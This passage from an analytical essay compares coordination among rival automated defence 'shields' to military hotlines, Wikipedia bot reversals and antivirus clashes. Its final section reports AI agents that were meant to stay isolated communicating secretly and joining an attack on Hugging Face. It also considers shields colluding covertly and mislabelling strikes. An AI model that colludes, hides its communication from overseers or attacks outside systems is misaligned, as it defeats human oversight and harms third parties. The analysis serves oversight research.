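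The shields' controllers could adopt rules of this kind fairly easily. For instance, A and B could agree that neither would lock a weapon-guiding radar on to the other's interceptors. In 2014, Pacific navies adopted a non-binding code that discourages ships and aircraft from doing this to one another. Such a rule would need an exception for stopping a rogue, and a controller planning an attack could claim that exception.

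The American and Russian arrangement over Syria was narrower. Russia began bombing there in September 2015, in airspace where an American-led coalition was already flying. In October the two governments agreed on safe distances, radio frequencies and a telephone line between their headquarters, but they did not agree to share targets or intelligence. Russia announced that it was suspending the arrangement in April 2017, after an American missile strike on a Syrian air base, and again that June, after an American jet shot down a Syrian one, but American officers said that calls continued. In 2023 they complained that Russian pilots were ignoring the agreed rules and harassing American drones.

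The best evidence for the arrangement is that neither side shot down the other's crewed aircraft over Syria, though both governments badly wanted to avoid a war, which may also explain this. The phone line was less useful when one party disowned a force. In February 2018, fighters including Russian mercenaries attacked a post held by American troops and their Syrian partners. The Americans called the Russian headquarters, which said the attackers weren't its forces. The Americans then killed many of the attackers from the air. A's government could likewise disown interceptors it had sent.

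In June 2000, Presidents Clinton and Putin agreed to the most ambitious plan, a centre in Moscow where American and Russian officers would sit together day and night and compare warning data on missile launches. This was meant to keep either country from mistaking a harmless rocket for an attack, as Russian warning crews briefly had in 1995 with a Norwegian research rocket. The two militaries had already run a temporary version in Colorado around New Year 2000, in case the date change disrupted their computers. But negotiators could not settle who would pay taxes and who would be liable for accidents, and relations then worsened. Presidents Obama and Medvedev revived the plan in 2009, but the centre still did not open.

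The centre would have suited shields better than a hotline does, because B and C could compare their sensor records instead of relying on what A's government said. It also needed far more from the two governments. Naval officers could run the 1972 agreement themselves, and the Syrian line needed little more than a telephone, but the centre needed a building, a budget, a legal status for foreign officers and years of political patience. Controllers who want a similar centre would do well to open it before they deploy anything.

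The newest arrangement is a US-China channel for AI incidents, which the United States announced along with a continuing dialogue on 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. China's statement used a different name for the dialogue. The channel is too new to have a record, but earlier lines between the two countries have failed when relations were bad. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. Shields could avoid that failure by sending warnings automatically, whether or not the ministers were speaking, but B's government would still have to decide whether to believe those warnings from A's shield.

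## Automated defenders that act on one another in software

Wikipedia keeps a public record of nearly every edit, including those in which one automated program, or bot, undoes another's work, whereas no air force has counted how often its defences come close to firing on each other. Volunteers write the bots to do chores such as repairing links and removing vandalism. Most bots do maintenance and only a few defend anything, but many bots with different owners work on the same articles.

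### Counting reversals on Wikipedia

*Even good bots fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2017) measures disagreement between Wikipedia bots by counting reversals, in which one bot undoes another's edit by restoring the earlier version of the article. It covers 13 language editions from 2001 to 2010 and concludes that the bots' "fights" sometimes lasted for years.

On English Wikipedia, a bot reversed other bots' edits 105 times on average over the decade, compared with 24 times on the German edition and 185 on the Portuguese one. The averages for all 13 editions imply about 190,000 reversals. Human editors on the English edition reversed one another three times on average, but they edited far less. About 0.2% of bots' edits reversed another bot, while about 8% of people's edits reversed another person.

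Bots on Wikipedia were more likely than people to reverse each other's edits. On the English edition, among pairs with any reversals, 46% of bot pairs had each reversed the other at least once, compared with 9% of human pairs. Tsvetkova and colleagues thought this was probably because owners ran their bots without a formal way to coordinate. They found that most of the disagreement involved bots that maintained links between language editions. Wikipedia began moving those links to a central database in 2013, so they believed the conflict had since ended.

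Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, doubted that most reversals between Wikipedia's bots were conflict. They collected 924,945 such reversals in seven language editions from 2001 to 2016. The largest burst came in March 2013, when a bot called Addbot undid 146,614 edits by other bots on the English edition in about 20 days. Addbot was deleting links that a new database had made redundant, and its owner had obtained permission beforehand, but a raw count of reversals would make this the worst attack in the record.

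Many other reversals began when people renamed articles. When somebody changes a title, a bot updates the older titles that point to it. If somebody else changes the title back, another bot updates them again, restoring the earlier text exactly. The first study's team had given journalists one such case as an example of a fight. Both bots ran the same code, and only the human editors disagreed, over the spaces around a dash.

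### How to tell a fight from upkeep

Geiger and Halfaker found that half of the reversals in articles came more than 62 days after the original edit, whereas bots in real conflict tended to respond within minutes or days. In 94% of cases the reverted bot did not respond, and only 1.5% of reversals were part of a series of more than two between the same bots on the same article.

Neither measure shows why a particular reversal was made, so they read the edit histories, permissions and discussions behind selected cases and drew up a list of typical kinds of upkeep. They sorted the remaining reversals by searching for more than 60 text patterns in the short notes that bots attach to their edits, and checked random samples by hand.

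About 96% of the reversals in articles were repairs to article titles or language links. Geiger and Halfaker estimated that at most 4% were real conflict. They also made a stricter count, which included only reversals that happened within 180 days, had no routine explanation, and involved two bots that had reversed each other more than once on the same page. These made up 3,007 of 561,936 reversals, or about 0.5%.

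The real fights had several causes:

| Bots | What happened | Cause | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathbot and FrescoBot | 41 reversals between April 2010 and October 2012 | They wrote the same link in different ways | Somebody pointed it out and the owner changed the program |
| AnomieBOT and Cyberbot II | 396 reversals in July 2016, including 41 on one page in four days | A bug made Cyberbot II damage references that it was meant to repair | Its owner switched it off and fixed the bug |
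| RussBot and Cydebot | A short exchange in 2009 over a category of video games | An administrator updated one bot's instructions but not the other's | RussBot's owner corrected the instructions |
| Mathbot and several link-repair bots | Repeated reversals on lists of mathematical topics | The owners disagreed about what the lists should link to | Two months of public debate, then separate lists |

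Only the last of these four cases began with a disagreement between owners. The other three came from poor coordination and ended once somebody noticed them. In every conflict that Geiger and Halfaker examined, Wikipedia's editors had already found and resolved the problem.

Wikipedia's rules make this easier. A bot needs approval before it can edit articles, its owner must answer complaints, and any administrator can block it. Bots also usually have to wait about ten seconds between edits. A, B and C would have no administrator, and a shield that paused to let people catch up might let an attack through.

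The 0.5% figure warrants some caution. Both researchers were long-standing Wikipedia contributors, and Halfaker worked for the foundation that runs the site, though they published their data and code so others could check the result. Their figures also include the mass removal of language links after 2012, which added many harmless reversals, so the share of real conflict may have been higher in the decade the first study covered.

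### What to count between shields

An inspector who counted every time one shield cancelled another's command could overstate how often the shields conflict. For example, the count would include B reopening the airspace around the laboratory after A's planned one-hour closure had ended. If such cancellations resembled those on Wikipedia, only about 5 in 1,000, or at most 40, would be real conflicts. Reporting all 1,000 as clashes could frighten governments into arming against shields that were working together well.

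But the tests that worked for Wikipedia could miss the most dangerous event, a single strike in which A disables B's shield and B cannot reply. The stricter count included only bots that had reversed each other more than once, so it would exclude that strike. It would also miss collusion. An inspector would need to record how much damage each action did and which abuses nobody opposed.

The explanations attached to actions can also be wrong. While Cyberbot II was damaging references, its notes described the edits as "rescuing" sources. A's shield might similarly label a strike as routine maintenance, because of a bug or on orders from A's government. An inspector would have to compare at least a sample of the labels with what the shield did.

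The comparison is limited mainly because Wikipedia keeps old versions of its articles. Two bots can reverse each other's edits 41 times and leave nothing worse than a faulty reference, which an editor can fix. If A's interceptors destroyed B's sensors by mistake, correcting the software would not restore the sensors.

### Two antivirus programs on one computer

A typical antivirus program checks files as other programs open them, and can block a file or quarantine it by moving it somewhere it can't run. To do this, it needs deep access to the computer. The security blog Darknet (2006) pointed out that security products often have to do things that look like malware (software written to do harm). Two antivirus programs on the same computer may therefore wrongly identify each other as an attack.

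In February 2006, Microsoft updated a test version of its Windows AntiSpyware program. According to CRN's *Microsoft Says Symantec Software Is Spyware*, the update mistook a Windows setting used by two Symantec antivirus products for part of a program that steals passwords. Microsoft's program prompted users to remove the setting, and if they did, the Symantec products stopped working. Asking users first didn't prevent the damage, because most of them had no way to tell that the warning was wrong.

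Microsoft soon issued a corrected update, and Symantec released a free repair tool. InformationWeek's *Microsoft Fixes Flag That Says Symantec Software Is Spyware* reports that the two companies, though competitors in security software, worked together to help the affected customers. TechSpot expected few customers to be affected, because the mistake required a business product and a consumer test program on the same machine. Neither company had reason to fear that the other was about to destroy it, and both wanted to keep their customers.

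Windows now avoids most such clashes by letting only one product act at a time. Microsoft says that on an ordinary Windows 10 or 11 computer, its own antivirus program, Defender, normally turns itself off when the user installs a competing one. Defender can turn itself back on automatically if the other product expires or stops providing protection. On computers enrolled in Microsoft's security service for businesses, Defender instead becomes passive, which means it keeps receiving updates but leaves real-time blocking to the other product.

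Microsoft Defender switches out of active mode when a part of Windows called the Security Center signals that another antivirus program is present. If somebody disables the Security Center, Defender stays active and the two programs may conflict. On Windows servers, administrators have to make the switch themselves. Defence systems controlled by separate governments would have no common operating system to determine which one should be active.

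Taking turns also gives up much of the benefit of having two defences, because a malicious file that the active product misses gets in even if the passive one would have caught it.

A passive Defender can recover part of this loss through an optional mode that removes threats the active product missed, but only after they have got in. That may be soon enough for a stolen password, which its owner can change, but not for an engineered virus that has already left the laboratory. Microsoft recommends this mode, while Trend Micro's *Coexistence of Deep Security Agent with Microsoft Defender Antivirus* tells customers not to turn it on.

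Microsoft also advises administrators to add Defender to the other product's list of files to ignore, and the other product to Defender's. This should prevent mistakes like the one in 2006, but it means that neither program checks the other closely. If an attacker took control of the active product, the passive one might be set to ignore the files the attacker had changed.

The equivalent for shields would be to put A on duty and keep B on standby. They would no longer fire on each other by mistake or give a pilot conflicting orders. But Defender returns when its competitor stops working, and a rogue shield would still be working, so B would stay on standby. To stop A from abusing its power, B has to watch A and be able to act while A is active, and the Windows arrangement removes that overlap.

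### AI agents that did not stay separate

Future shields would probably rely on AI systems, and people who want several shields expect the systems under different controllers to stay separate. An incident in July 2026 showed that such separation can fail. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) and meant to keep them isolated from one another. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

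The investigation was for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. One of the investigators, Cotra (2026), wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she had expected to find either a few agents that had broken out separately or several that had come from a single agent. The numbers are approximate because the records were incomplete and the investigators relied heavily on AI tools they described as often unreliable. The agents that communicated were a small minority of those OpenAI had launched.

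This weakens one defence against collusion, which is to divide the evidence between B and C and keep them from bargaining with each other. The incident suggests that designers can't assume AI systems won't communicate just because nobody meant to give them a channel. Shields would already have a channel for exchanging sensor records. Their software might use it to coordinate without either government agreeing to it, and an inspector who looked only for a deal between the governments would miss the coordination.

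However, all the agents in the incident had one controller, OpenAI. They were also taking the same tests and shared an interest in passing them, so they had little reason to oppose one another. The case is therefore evidence about whether separation holds, but not about how systems with rival owners would behave. The three governments would run their shields on different machines and give them different goals, and each would have good reason to search for secret messages between its own shield and the others. If they had bought similar models, though, the systems searching for those messages might miss the same ones.

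In a closer test, researchers would give agents from several developers conflicting goals and a legitimate channel for sharing evidence, and reward each agent for exposing abuse by the others. The researchers could then see whether the agents reported one another or agreed to stay quiet.
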